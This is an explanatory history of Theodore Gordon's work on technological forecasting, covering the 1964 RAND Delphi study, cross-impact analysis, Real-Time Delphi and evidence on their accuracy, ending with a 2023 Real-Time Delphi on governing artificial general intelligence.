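# Theodore Gordon's influence on technological forecasting and later AI expert surveys

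## Theodore Gordon and the 1964 Delphi study

Theodore J. Gordon was an American aerospace engineer who became one of the founders of technological forecasting, the attempt to estimate when new technologies will arrive and what they will change. In the early 1960s he was a consultant to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, that did much of its work for the US Air Force. He went on to co-found the Institute for the Future in 1968, set up a consulting firm called The Futures Group in 1971, and co-found The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, in 1996. He died in 2024. Gordon co-wrote the study that made the Delphi method widely known, and later helped to create two other ways of getting forecasts from experts, cross-impact analysis and Real-Time Delphi. Researchers now regularly ask specialists in artificial intelligence (AI)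 when machines will be able to do particular tasks. Their questions often resemble those Gordon asked in 1963, though it is harder to establish whether they came from him.

In the Delphi method, organisers send a panel of experts a series of questionnaires, called rounds. The experts answer anonymously, and before each new round they see a summary of the group's answers and reasons. The panel members never meet because, as Gordon and Helmer (1964) explained in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, people in face-to-face discussions give way to a persuasive speaker, stick to opinions they have already voiced in public, and drift towards the majority. The organisers decide which numbers and arguments go back to the panel, which gives them a good deal of influence over later rounds.

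Olaf Helmer, Gordon's co-author, had been working on the method at RAND for more than a decade. In the early 1950s he and his colleague Norman Dalkey tried it on a military problem, asking a few experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. They did not publish their account until 1963. In 1959 Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher supplied some theory in "On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences", arguing that researchers in a field without exact laws can still make reasonable predictions if they use expert judgement systematically.

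Gordon joined for a much broader exercise, which covered science, technology and world affairs up to fifty years ahead. Gordon and Helmer argued that governments already rely on intuition when they plan schools, cities and weapons decades in advance. Since this guessing is unavoidable, they thought it better to collect the guesses systematically from people who know the subject. They called the work "forecasting", meaning mapping out possible futures, and kept "predicting" for naming a single one. The method soon reached general readers as well. Time's *The Futurists*, an essay on people who study the future, mentions Delphi alongside scenario writing and computer models.

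### How the study worked

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 were RAND staff and 7 were RAND consultants, so slightly more than half had ties to RAND, which ran the study. The other respondents included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the physicist Dennis Gabor. Engineers were the largest professional group (20), followed by physical scientists (17) and mathematicians and logicians (14), and the list of professions does not include computing.

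The study had six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each went through four rounds about two months apart. The organisers got back 348 questionnaires, an average of 14.5 per panel per round. They also sent everyone the other panels' questionnaires. Some people filled those in too, and the organisers counted them as members of those panels from then on.

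The science panel shows the procedure best. In round one, its members listed inventions they thought the world urgently needed and could have within fifty years. The organisers merged the suggestions into 49 items. In round two, respondents divided 100 percentage points among a series of time intervals for each item, according to how likely they thought it was to arrive in each interval. The organisers used these figures to work out each respondent's 50% date for the item, the year by which the respondent gave it an even chance of having happened.

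They then put all the 50% dates for an item in order. The median was the middle date, and the quartile range covered the middle half of the dates, leaving out the earliest quarter and the latest quarter. The study used this range as its measure of agreement. For reliable weather forecasts, for example, the median was 1975 and the quartile range was 1972 to 1988.

The organisers judged that the panel had reached a reasonable consensus on 10 of the 49 items. In round three they announced these items and invited objections. They also asked again about 17 of the other 39, and asked anyone whose date fell outside the majority's range to give reasons. In round four they did much the same with the items still in dispute, but also showed the panel the minority's arguments.

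### The machine-intelligence question

In round two, the organisers asked the automation panel when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The answers varied widely, and the upper quartile was "never", meaning that at least a quarter of the panel did not expect it to happen.

In round two, a quarter of the panel had answered "never". For round three, the organisers replaced the question with one about when a machine would be available that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, with a quartile range from 1985 to 2025. In round four they kept this wording but explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartile range narrowed to 1984–2000.

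This doesn't show that the experts learned from one another, because what they were asked also changed. A machine could score 150 on an IQ test without being anywhere near the most significant intelligence on earth, so a respondent whose views hadn't changed would probably have given an earlier date in round three. The gloss in round four made the target easier still, because a machine no longer had to understand anything in the ordinary sense of the word.

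The respondents also changed between rounds. The automation panel returned 10 questionnaires in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth, so at least nine people who answered in the fourth round had not answered in the second. Only 15% of the panel's members took part in all four rounds, which, given the number of questionnaires, works out at four people out of 26.

Feedback may still have had an effect. In the round-four questionnaire, the organisers passed on a minority argument for an earlier date, which was that problems such as general pattern recognition would be solved by then, and the median did move earlier. But they introduced the gloss in the same round, so nobody can now separate the two effects. To isolate the effect of feedback, they would have had to keep the wording and the panel fixed.

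The science panel provides a rough comparison, since it had an item with almost the original wording. Its members put the event decades away, if it came at all. The organisers treated that as a consensus and never offered this panel the IQ-test version. The two panels had different members, so the comparison proves little, but it suggests that the wording mattered a great deal.

Gordon and Helmer presented the item as an example of what clearer wording could do and did not credit feedback. They added that they saw no general pattern of rewording leading to better agreement. They were just as careful about the science panel's question on personality-changing drugs, where the median went from 2050 to 2000 to 1983. The questions and the panel's membership had both changed, and they only conjectured that sharper wording had helped to narrow the range.

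### How much the panels converged

Across the repeated questions on science, automation, space and weapons, the final quartile range was typically five-eighths as wide as the original. The range narrowed least for the automation panel, where the median ratio of final to original width was 0.73, compared with 0.60 for science, 0.61 for weapons and 0.63 for space. Delphi researchers call this narrowing convergence. It measures agreement, and a panel can converge on a wrong date. Testing whether Delphi makes forecasts more accurate required controlled experiments, which came later.

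The five-eighths figure also excludes some items. The organisers dropped some questions that had drawn very divergent answers and that they thought unimportant, and Gordon and Helmer say they cannot guess whether those answers would have converged. Answers to some of the questions they did pursue still varied widely. On a direct link between the human brain and a computer, the science panel ended with a median of 2020 and a range from 1990 to "never", and the automation panel with a median of 2010 and a range from 1985 to 2600.

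They found that the quartile range was, on average, about as wide as the time remaining until the median date, and that the median sat about a third of the way up from the lower end. If the median was *x* years ahead, the middle half of the answers would therefore run from roughly ⅔*x* to 1⅔*x* years ahead. For an event with a median date of 2000, 36 years from the time of writing, that gives 1988 to 2024. The IQ-test machine, with a median 26 years off, should have had a range of about 26 years by this rule, but its range was 16, so the panel agreed more closely about it than was usual at that distance.

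The organisers also asked three of the panels for the year by which they were 90% sure an event would have happened. The 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date, so an event with a 50% chance of happening within ten years would typically have a 90% chance of happening within eighteen.

### What Gordon and Helmer thought was wrong with it

The study contains a long list of its own faults, and most of the later complaints about Delphi are already in it.

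Gordon and Helmer accepted that substituting too many panel members hinders convergence. They suggested putting respondents under some form of contract and cutting the gap between rounds from two months to one, since the long waits had probably caused some participants to drop out. The world can also change during a long gap. The war panel's estimates fell between June 1963 and January 1964, and this seems to have been partly a response to events, since none of the people who answered both times had raised their estimate of the chance of war within ten years.

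Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous. One respondent pointed out that people who agreed about everything in technology and politics could still give answers at opposite ends of a range because they had read the question differently. Gordon and Helmer answered that precise questions tend to turn into legal prose, which puts respondents off, but that they should have tried harder. They also admitted that they had asked for a single date for things that would plainly happen gradually.

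The panelists' competence was also uneven. Each panel covered a field too wide for any member to know all of it, and the volunteers from other panels made this worse. Another respondent would have preferred one expert's opinion to the same opinion diluted by a crowd of guessers. As a remedy, Gordon and Helmer preferred to let everyone answer every question and rate their own competence on each, although they did not know how to compare one person's self-rating with another's.

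The objection to averaging is more serious. Reporting a median and quartile range hides outlying opinions, which may be right. Gordon and Helmer replied that Delphi in principle protects dissenters, because the organisers ask for their reasons and the rest of the panel then has to consider them. This protection depends on the organisers' diligence, and Gordon and Helmer conceded that they had not pressed hard enough for minority reasons or given the panel a proper chance to criticise them. They thought an extra round would have been worth the trouble.

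One panellist worried that some forecasts change what they forecast. If experts announce that a war is likely, governments may act to prevent it, so it may not make sense to state a probability at all. Gordon and Helmer answered mathematically. Let *f(x)* be the chance that the event happens if the experts publicly put its probability at *x*. If the announcement makes no difference, *f(x)* is the same for every *x*. It rises with *x* for a self-fulfilling forecast and falls for a self-defeating one. In each case the curve has a point where *f(x)* = *x*, and a respondent who names that number will be right even after everyone has heard it. (The falling case needs a curve without jumps, which they take for granted.) This resolves the circularity, but it doesn't stop respondents from shading their answers to influence policy, a temptation Gordon and Helmer agreed was real.

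### The forecasts against events

*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short article for RAND, reviews the 1964 forecasts. Bauman counts artificial organs, oral contraception, automated translation and the loss of some jobs to robots among the successes. The failures include control of gravity, control of ageing, and a population forecast that was out by about 80 years. RAND was assessing its own study, and the assessment is quite generous, since Bauman mostly asks whether something had happened by 2020, not whether it happened when the panel expected. Bauman also wrongly attributes to a panellist the idea of using gravity control to lift enemy troops off the ground. Gordon and Helmer drew that military use from the science panel's item, and the panel had put gravity control at 2063, with an upper quartile of "never".

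The dates give a harsher test.

| Forecast in 1964 | Median date (quartile range) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication system | 1968 (1967–1970) | In service in 1969 |
| Automated language translators | 1972 | Decades late |
| Automation of office work and services displaces 25% of the work force | 1975 | Did not happen |
| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No power station by 2000 |
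| Machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | Not before the 2020s |

The panels did well on technologies that engineers were already building. Space forecasts for the next fifteen years had very narrow ranges, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the space programmes' firm timetables. The space panel did badly on later developments, and the study's summary of the world in 1984 includes a permanent base on the Moon. The population panel, by contrast, underestimated change. Its figures imply about 5.1 billion people in 2000, about a billion too few.

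The forecast of automatic translation by 1972 soon looked wrong. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites an advisory committee that reported in 1966 that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The US government then cancelled its funding for machine translation. Anyone who had planned around the 1972 date would have been badly misled, although Bauman is right that we have automatic translators today.

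The office forecast is harder to judge, because "displacement" could mean unemployment or just a change of job. Neither had happened on that scale by 1975, and clerical employment in the United States grew over the decade. Almost all members of the automation panel thought unemployment from automation was a very serious problem. A third expected social upheavals, but the majority thought counter-measures would prevent them. Of ten such measures, the panel rated creating new kinds of work highest and laws to protect household and service jobs from automation lowest.

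The panel's forecast of 1990 for the IQ-test machine was some three decades too early, but it was restrained compared with some predictions by people closest to the subject. Muehlhauser, who places the peak of early AI hype between 1956 and 1973, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1962 guess that machines would be improving themselves explosively by about 1978.

Gordon and Helmer claimed no reliability for any of these dates. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, offers a reasonable defence of publishing such forecasts anyway. It argues that a forecast will often be inaccurate but can still help a planner if it separates avoidable uncertainty from uncertainty that nobody can remove. However, a planner cannot tell from a narrower quartile range which kind of uncertainty has gone. In round three the automation panel's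 range for the IQ-test machine ran to 2025, late enough to include the first half of the 2020s. By round four the range ended at 2000, so the panel was in closer agreement but, on this question, further from the truth.

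## Cross-impact analysis and the growth of technological forecasting

Panelists in the 1964 study dated each event separately, although many of the events affect one another. The number of people the earth can support depends partly on how much food it can grow, but the population panel made its forecast while the science panel was separately estimating when synthetic protein and large-scale ocean farming would arrive. The organisers had no procedure for revising one forecast when another changed.

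Cross-impact analysis is meant to fill this gap by estimating how one event would change the probability of others. Gordon recalls in *Cross-Impact Method* (1994) that he and Helmer developed it in 1966 and first used it in *Future*, a game that the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away as a promotion. Each card described a possible event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the probabilities of other events, for example raising that of event 12 by 10% and lowering that of event 53 by 15%. Players could also invest in an event to make it more likely, and sometimes the best investment was in a different event that would help bring about the one they wanted.

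### From a game to a computer program

Gordon and a colleague, H. Hayward, turned the game into a computer program at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). They described it in "Initial Experiments with the Cross-Impact Matrix Method of Forecasting", published in the journal Futures in 1968. They listed a set of events and gave each an initial probability of happening by a given date. For every pair, they then judged whether the first event would make the second more or less likely, how strongly, and after what delay. They recorded these judgements in a table, the cross-impact matrix.

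The program picked an event and used a random number to decide whether it happened. If it did, the program adjusted the probabilities of the other events. It then moved on to the next event, until it had decided them all. It repeated the whole process a thousand times, and the share of runs in which an event happened became its new probability. Statisticians call this method Monte Carlo simulation.

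Gordon and Hayward's adjustment rule comes to this. Suppose one event happens *m* years from now, and another has probability *P* of happening within *t* years. The new probability of the second event is

*P′* = *P* + *s* × ((*t* − *m*)/*t*) × *P*(1 − *P*)

where *s* runs from −1 for a strongly inhibiting effect to +1 for a strongly favourable one. If *P* is 0.4, *s* is 0.5 and the first event happens halfway to the target date, the probability rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.06, to 0.46. An event that happens on the target date itself has no effect, because it has no time to act.

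The rule keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, but Gordon and Hayward chose it largely for convenience and invited others to try alternatives. Selwyn Enzer, who worked with Gordon on later versions, pointed out that it allows the largest change when *P* is 0.5 and very little when *P* is near 0 or 1. Even a decisive event can raise another event's probability from 20% to no more than 36%. The rule also makes no adjustment when an event does not happen, which Gordon and Hayward considered an oversimplification.

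Gordon and Hayward tried the program on two cases and supplied all the estimates themselves. They reconstructed the American decision to deploy the Minuteman missile and examined the future of transport. The probability of fast underground trains rose more than that of any other means of travel, and they suggested that changing tastes and new technology might favour these trains. But they had put those influences into the matrix, so the result only demonstrates how the method works. To test the method, they would have had to compare forecasts made with and without a matrix against what later happened.

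### Checking that the judgements agree

Later versions ask directly for conditional probabilities, such as the probability of B if A happens, written P(B|A). The answers can contradict the probabilities that the same people have already given for A and B, since probability theory requires that

P(B) = P(B|A)P(A) + P(B|not A)(1 − P(A))

Suppose a panel gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.4, then says that B would have a probability of 0.9 if A happened. The equation becomes 0.4 = 0.45 + 0.5 × P(B|not A), so P(B|not A) would have to be −0.1, which is impossible. The highest value the panel can give for P(B|A) is 0.8, which implies that B never happens without A.

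There can be a lower limit too. In Gordon's example, one event has a probability of 0.5 and another 0.6. Out of 100 possible futures, the first happens in 50 and the second in 60, so both must happen in at least 10. The probability of the first event, given the second, must therefore be between 0.17 and 0.83.

When an answer fell outside the limits, Enzer had a computer make the smallest correction that would remove the contradiction. Gordon thought the participants should decide which of their judgements to change, and he considered what they learned from doing so one of the method's main benefits. The limits apply only if participants took the other events into account when they gave their initial probabilities. In some versions of the method, they instead judge each event as if none of the others had happened.

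The later versions also replace Gordon and Hayward's rule with one based on odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If A raises the probability of B from 0.25 to 0.6, it raises the odds from 0.33 to 1.5, a factor of 4.5. The program multiplies B's current odds by 4.5 in every run where A happens first, and uses a different factor if A doesn't happen. This answers Enzer's objection, because an event that multiplies the odds by 20 can raise a 20% chance to 83%.

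A matrix can pass the check and still be inconsistent. Gordon illustrates the method with five events in the chemical industry, including a sixfold growth in the use of plastics, with a probability of 0.15, and more government intervention in innovation, with a probability of 0.2. In his matrix, the growth of plastics raises the probability of intervention to 0.3, while intervention lowers the probability of the growth in plastics to 0.1. Both numbers are within the limits, and they make causal sense because a boom in plastics might lead to regulation, which would then slow the boom. But they can't both be conditional probabilities in the ordinary sense, because if a plastics boom makes intervention more likely, then a boom must also be more likely given intervention. Experts who fill in a matrix are probably thinking about what causes what, but the equation treats their answers as statements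 about which events occur together.

One of the method's main attractions is that it can follow long chains of effects, but these chains make hardly any difference in Gordon's example. When he makes government intervention certain and runs the matrix again, the probability of declining returns on conventional research rises from 0.2 to 0.29. The matrix gives a probability of 0.4 if intervention happens. The result is lower because the program takes events in random order, so in about half the runs it determines what happens to research returns before it reaches intervention. The average of 0.2 and 0.4 is 0.3, almost exactly what the simulation produced, and the other three changes in this test fit the same pattern.

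### Objections to the method

A matrix of *n* events needs *n*² − *n* judgements, which is 90 for ten events and 1,560 for forty. Gordon says of the largest matrices that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Enzer's remedy was to ask people to rate each event's importance and keep only the highest-rated events. Analysts can also change one uncertain judgement and run the matrix again. If the results barely change, the analysts needn't spend much effort refining that judgement.

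Considering events only in pairs also misses effects that depend on three. For instance, cheap batteries and a dense network of chargers might each increase electric car use only a little, but together increase it a great deal. Dalkey pointed out in 1972 that analysts cannot work out the probability of a whole scenario from pairs without a further assumption about such combinations. Asking how each pair of events affects every third event would take 360 questions for ten events and 29,640 for forty. Gordon accepted that the neglected combinations might be important but had no practical way to include them.

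The most damaging objection is that people may be no better at judging conditional probabilities than ordinary ones. If so, the matrix replaces a few uncertain guesses with hundreds of them. Gordon said that the method's assumption on this point "is unproved", and in 1994, nearly thirty years after the game, he still listed it as a matter for research. He defended the method by arguing that breaking a forecast into parts usually teaches people something about the subject. That is a good reason to use a matrix in a planning discussion, but it doesn't show that the resulting probabilities are reliable.

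### Institutes, companies and a journal

Much of the early development took place at the Institute for the Future, which Helmer went on to lead. According to Oxenfeldt's *Futurism* (1973), the institute's prospectus envisaged an initial budget of a million dollars a year and a professional staff of several hundred within a few years. The institute produced Rochberg, Gordon and Helmer's *The Use of Cross-Impact Matrices for Forecasting and Planning* (1970) and Gordon, Rochberg and Enzer's *Research on Cross-Impact Techniques with Applications to Selected Problems in Economics* (1970). Enzer's *Delphi and Cross-Impact Techniques* (1970) presented the two methods as an effective combination. In his work, Delphi panels supplied the events and estimates, whereas Gordon and Hayward had had to supply their own.

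At The Futures Group, Gordon's consulting firm, his colleague John Stover combined cross-impact analysis with computer models of whole economies, starting with Uruguay's. Others developed versions that owed less to Gordon. Julius Kane used continuous quantities instead of events, Murray Turoff devised a way to generate scenarios from a matrix, and researchers at the Battelle Institute in Geneva built further versions. The Central Intelligence Agency used the method to study the future of Rhodesia, and consultants in France applied it to air traffic in Paris and to nuclear power. In *Delphic Predictions and Cross Impact Simulation*, Dajani and Gilbert (1975) recommended both Delphi and cross-impact analysis to town planners.

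Delphi spread much further. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, guessed that well over a hundred studies were finished, under way or planned, and credited Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study with "a very large boost in general interest". He added that the study had coincided with a surge of interest in long-range forecasting, so the method might have spread without it, though probably more slowly. Linstone and Turoff (1975), in a collection of papers also called *The Delphi Method*, say the number of studies may have reached 1,000 by 1974. They trace much of the early work outside defence to the 1964 study and Helmer and Rescher's philosophical paper, and say that pure forecasting Delphis still used many of the 1964 study's techniques.

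Aerospace companies and the armed services took up Delphi because they had to decide years in advance which technologies to pay for. Linstone and Turoff's book has a chapter on its use at Bell Canada and others on steel and plastics. Japan's Science and Technology Agency ran the largest Delphi up to that time, a national forecast, in 1970–71. It repeated the exercise every few years, which made Delphi a regular part of government planning there.

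Some users also changed the method's purpose. Turoff's "policy Delphi" collects arguments for and against different courses of action and doesn't try to bring the panel to agreement. Irene Jillson used it to study American drug policy, with a panel that included researchers, officials and people who ran treatment programmes. These studies kept the anonymous questionnaires and feedback but focused much less on predicting when inventions would appear, so Gordon influenced them less than Turoff did.

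In 1969 Harold Linstone, a mathematician who had worked at RAND and in the aerospace industry, became the founding editor of the journal Technological Forecasting, soon renamed Technological Forecasting and Social Change. Gordon wrote for it and served on its editorial board. The original cross-impact paper had appeared in Futures, but much of the later work was published in Linstone's journal. Six of the works in Gordon's 1994 reference list appeared there, including 1972 papers by Dalkey, Turoff and Kane and a 1976 paper by Gordon and Stover. Linstone and Turoff called the journal "a rich lode of material on Delphi" and took all four of their book's reprinted articles from it.

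The journal was still publishing this kind of work in 2011, when it ran *Scenario construction via Delphi and cross-impact analysis*, which combines Turoff's version of cross-impact analysis with a technique for mapping how events depend on one another. Researchers still used Gordon's ideas by then, but often in versions that other people had developed.

### Does Delphi make answers more accurate?

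Dalkey ran the experiments that the 1964 study lacked. In 1968 he and his colleagues at RAND asked students, mostly from UCLA, questions whose answers the researchers could look up in an almanac but the students were unlikely to know, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. Between rounds the students saw their group's median and quartiles.

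Dalkey reports that, in the main comparison of the first two rounds, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. So when the median moved, it moved towards the truth 64% of the time. Dalkey's explanation was that people who kept their first answer tended to be more accurate than people who changed theirs. When the others moved towards the middle of the group, they usually pulled the group's average closer to the answers of those who hadn't changed. This accounted for only part of the improvement.

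In a small comparison, the Delphi groups did better than face-to-face discussion groups on 13 questions and worse on 7, a difference that could easily have been chance. Dalkey also cites an experiment by Campbell in which students forecast 16 economic indicators. Delphi was more accurate for 13, and groups that worked however they liked were more accurate for 2.

Dalkey also found that people's answers moved toward the group's median much more than toward the true answer. He then tried passing on the reasons behind unusual answers, but this did not make the groups more accurate. The result was awkward for Gordon and Helmer, who had relied on such reasons to protect dissenters from the majority, though it came from a small experiment with students who had no special knowledge of the subject.

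Almanac questions, unlike forecasts, have answers that already exist. To see whether this difference mattered, Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, asked 151 students in eight groups to forecast economic, political and population figures up to about six months ahead. They obtained usable answers for 32 of the 40 questions. Four groups answered each question, which gave 128 comparisons between the first and second rounds. The median improved in 45 comparisons, got worse in 14 and did not change in 69.

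This is a better record than for the almanac questions, but the average error fell by only 3% or 4%. The spread of answers shrank much faster, so on 29 of the 32 questions the error grew relative to the spread, typically by a factor of 1.8. In the first round, the students tended to be further from the truth when they disagreed more, so the spread was a useful guide to the error. Anyone who used it the same way after feedback would have been overconfident. This suggests that the 1964 study's quartile ranges from before the panels saw any feedback may measure uncertainty better than the narrower final ones.

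### Sackman's attack

RAND published a much harsher judgement in *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), which examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the usual way of running them with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. Sackman complained that organisers chose "experts" unsystematically, asked vague questions and accepted snap judgements on complicated subjects. He cited evidence that experts often answered no differently from lay people. He attributed much of the agreement among participants to group pressure that the organisers had created. He wanted companies and governments to stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked.

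Dalkey's results support part of this. They show that people move towards the median whether or not it is right, which is close to what Sackman meant by manipulated agreement, but also that the group's answer improves more often than it gets worse. Sackman's broader conclusion, that most Delphi results were probably unreliable and invalid, was by his own account "suggested, but not proven". He also had not compared Delphi with other forecasting methods. The rigorous questionnaires he preferred would help with vague wording and careless sampling, but nobody could check their forecasts for the year 2000 any sooner than Delphi's.

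Several people replied to Sackman in Linstone's journal in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were badly run, but argued that this was no reason to condemn the method. Linstone and Turoff answered the common complaint that good panels are hard to choose by saying that every committee has the same problem. They also admitted that the use of Delphi had grown very fast given how few controlled experiments had been done. These are fair answers to the claim that Delphi cannot work, but they are less help to someone deciding whether to believe a particular forecast, because a careless study and a careful one can report equally narrow quartile ranges.

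Some of the forecasts soon looked too optimistic. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling (1977) asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi to review their predictions. The forecasts had been over-optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. In Japan, the 1977 forecast put a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium in 1989, six years later than the 1970 forecast had, and moved a type of advanced nuclear reactor from 1988 to 1999. Economic growth had since slowed, and the engineering had proved harder than expected. Dalkey and Brown's experiment could not have revealed errors of this kind, because its forecasts covered only a few months.

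## Real-Time Delphi and its use on artificial general intelligence

Gordon came to doubt that Delphi forecasts were especially accurate, writing in a handbook chapter that the method was "no more accurate, probably, than any expert, single or composite". He valued it mainly for collecting ideas and the reasons behind disagreements. His last major change to the method made it faster.

A Delphi round took two months in 1964. Rounds had since become shorter, but each could still easily take three weeks, and a three-round study took at least three to four months. Some participants always dropped out before the end. In 1993 Gordon and Jerome Glenn, with whom he later co-founded The Millennium Project, sent out 76 questionnaires on population and the environment. They got 42 back in the first round, and only 25 of those people answered the second.

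In 2004 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) gave a small-business grant to Articulate Software, a company run by Adam Pease. DARPA wanted a form of Delphi quick enough for tactical decisions. Gordon and Pease proposed a Delphi without rounds in *RT Delphi*, published in Technological Forecasting and Social Change in 2006. In their method, Real-Time Delphi, a single online questionnaire stays open for the whole study, and respondents can see the group's current answers and revise their own at any time.

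Many features of Real-Time Delphi already existed. In *Delphi Conferencing*, Turoff (1972) described a thirteen-week computer conference held in the spring of 1970. Twenty people across the United States logged in from terminals whenever they liked, made anonymous proposals and voted on them, while the computer kept a running count. By 2002, Turoff and his colleagues were describing a system in which thousands of people could change their votes during a discussion. The Futures Group, Gordon's old firm, had also built a voting machine for meetings. Each person had two knobs, one for an estimate and one for their confidence in it, and a screen showed how the group's answers were distributed. Gordon and Pease's main contribution was to combine these features in a questionnaire that a panel could answer over the internet.

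### How it works

A respondent logs in to a website and answers a question, for example with a year or a rating from 1 to 10. The program then recalculates the group's average or median, which the respondent can see along with the anonymous reasons other people have given. If the respondent's answer differs from the group's by more than a limit set by the organisers, the program flags it and asks for a reason, which other people can then read. Respondents can return at any time before the study closes and change their saved answers in light of newer responses. The organisers count each person's final answer.

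The program can also show how the answers are spread. In one of Gordon's examples, it divides the range from the lowest answer to the highest into five equal bands and counts the answers in each. The 60 answers average about 47, but the counts show that they are spread fairly evenly from 10 to 82, which means few people should feel out of line for disagreeing with the average.

In an ordinary online survey, respondents learn what the others think only when the organisers publish the results, when it is too late to change their answers. In a Delphi with rounds, respondents all get the same summary at the same stage. *Multi-Round compared to Real-Time Delphi for consensus in core outcome set*, the protocol for a medical trial, lists four features that define a Delphi: anonymity, iteration, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answers. Real-Time Delphi keeps the anonymity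 but makes iteration optional, and the feedback people get depends on when they log in.

Real-Time Delphi also removes the pause between rounds, which the organisers used in 1964 to select arguments and reword questions. Organisers have less chance to steer the panel, because respondents can read each other's reasons directly. But if a question turns out to be ambiguous halfway through, many people will already have answered it, and rewording it would mix answers to two different questions.

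### Trials of the method

Gordon and Pease illustrated the method with a Millennium Project exercise that prioritized strategies against terrorism by a lone individual. In *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study*, Gordon (2007) reported an early application in which an international panel considered developments for a set of energy scenarios. He concluded that it produced information as rich as a conventional Delphi would have, in much less time. But rich information does not guarantee accurate forecasts, and Gordon was assessing his own method.

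Gnatzy, Warth and colleagues (2011), in *Validating an innovative real-time Delphi approach*, compared real-time and conventional Delphi studies and found no significant differences in the results. This is weak evidence that the two methods are equivalent, because the studies also differed in participants, time and place, and these differences could have hidden an effect of the method.

Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to the two methods. Their 222 participants were parents, health workers and researchers, who rated which outcomes should be measured in trials of treatments for neonatal encephalopathy, a brain condition in newborns. In the real-time group, 83% completed the survey, compared with 54% who completed all three rounds in the multi-round group.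 The real-time survey was open for 14 weeks and the multi-round survey for 20.

Real-Time Delphi was clearly quicker. The completion rates make it look slightly better than it was, because participants could complete the real-time survey in one visit but had to come back twice to complete the other. The two groups reached different conclusions on 26 of the 92 items. Nobody can say which group was right, since the question was what people considered important. It is also unclear how much of the disagreement came from the method, because two groups of this size would probably have disagreed on some items even if they had used the same one.

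Most people in the real-time group never changed a rating. Quirke and colleagues concluded that it was not worth asking participants to complete three rounds when so few scores changed. The feedback itself may not have been worth having either. If hardly anyone revises an answer, a one-shot survey would give similar ratings for less work, although respondents could not read each other's reasons.

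### Early and late respondents

The main weakness of Real-Time Delphi is that respondents react to different information. Suppose a study asks when an event will happen, and the first five people answer 2030, 2032, 2035, 2060 and 2070. The sixth person sees a median of 2035. If most later respondents expect the event to take longer, someone who logs in during the last week might see a median of 2055. In a Delphi with rounds, both would have seen the same median before revising their answers. In Real-Time Delphi, the sixth person has to return to see the later median, and many people don't return.

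The order in which people answer could therefore affect the result. Dalkey had found that people move their answers towards the group's median, so a few unusual early answers might sway the next respondents, who would then influence the people after them. Quirke and colleagues found that, among participants who changed their ratings, later recruits tended to end up closer to the group's final average than earlier ones did. This could be a sign of such influence, but later recruits also saw an average that was already close to the final one, so they would have ended up closer to it even if everyone were equally easily swayed.

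Real-Time Delphi software varies in when it shows respondents the group's answers. Some versions show them only when a respondent returns, so anyone who visits only once answers without seeing them. Others show them straight after each question, as Quirke and colleagues' survey did, so people can reconsider during the same visit. The final figures may therefore combine answers that people have revised several times with answers they gave before seeing anyone else's. A narrow quartile range is hard to interpret unless the organisers publish how many people saw the feedback and how many changed their answers.

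Organisers can reduce the problem. Quirke and colleagues recruited 17 people to answer first, so that later participants would see a representative set of answers, and then invited those 17 back to see the results. In *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*, Steiner describes Durvey, a platform that can hide the group's answers until enough people have responded. It can also stop people from answering again until everyone has answered once, which in effect brings back rounds.

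### The study of AGI governance

At the end of his life, Gordon worked on a study that applied his Real-Time Delphi method to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Millennium Project ran it from 15 November to 31 December 2023 to find out what rules and institutions people thought the world would need for AGI. Glenn (2024) recalled in *A great gentle Giant has left us* that Gordon was still working on the analysis "to the end". He died within weeks of the study's closing date.

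The Millennium Project had first used interviews and statements to collect the views of 55 AGI experts and other prominent figures on 22 questions. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, paid for this phase. The project's staff used the answers to draw up 41 possible requirements for governing AGI and five models for international institutions, which they then put to a much broader panel.

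The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) defines AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously, using new and complex strategies to solve new problems at least as well as people do. The Millennium Project's invitation to the panel, *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), gave a looser definition that left out autonomy and code editing. Respondents may therefore have had different kinds of machine in mind, much as the automation panel did in 1964.

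The organisers asked participants to rate proposals, not to estimate when AGI would arrive or how likely anything was. One respondent volunteered a 90% chance of a "singularity event" within six years, but nobody asked the rest of the panel for a figure. The published report also says that many experts think AGI could exist in three to five years, but the organisers supplied that as background and it was not a finding of the Delphi.

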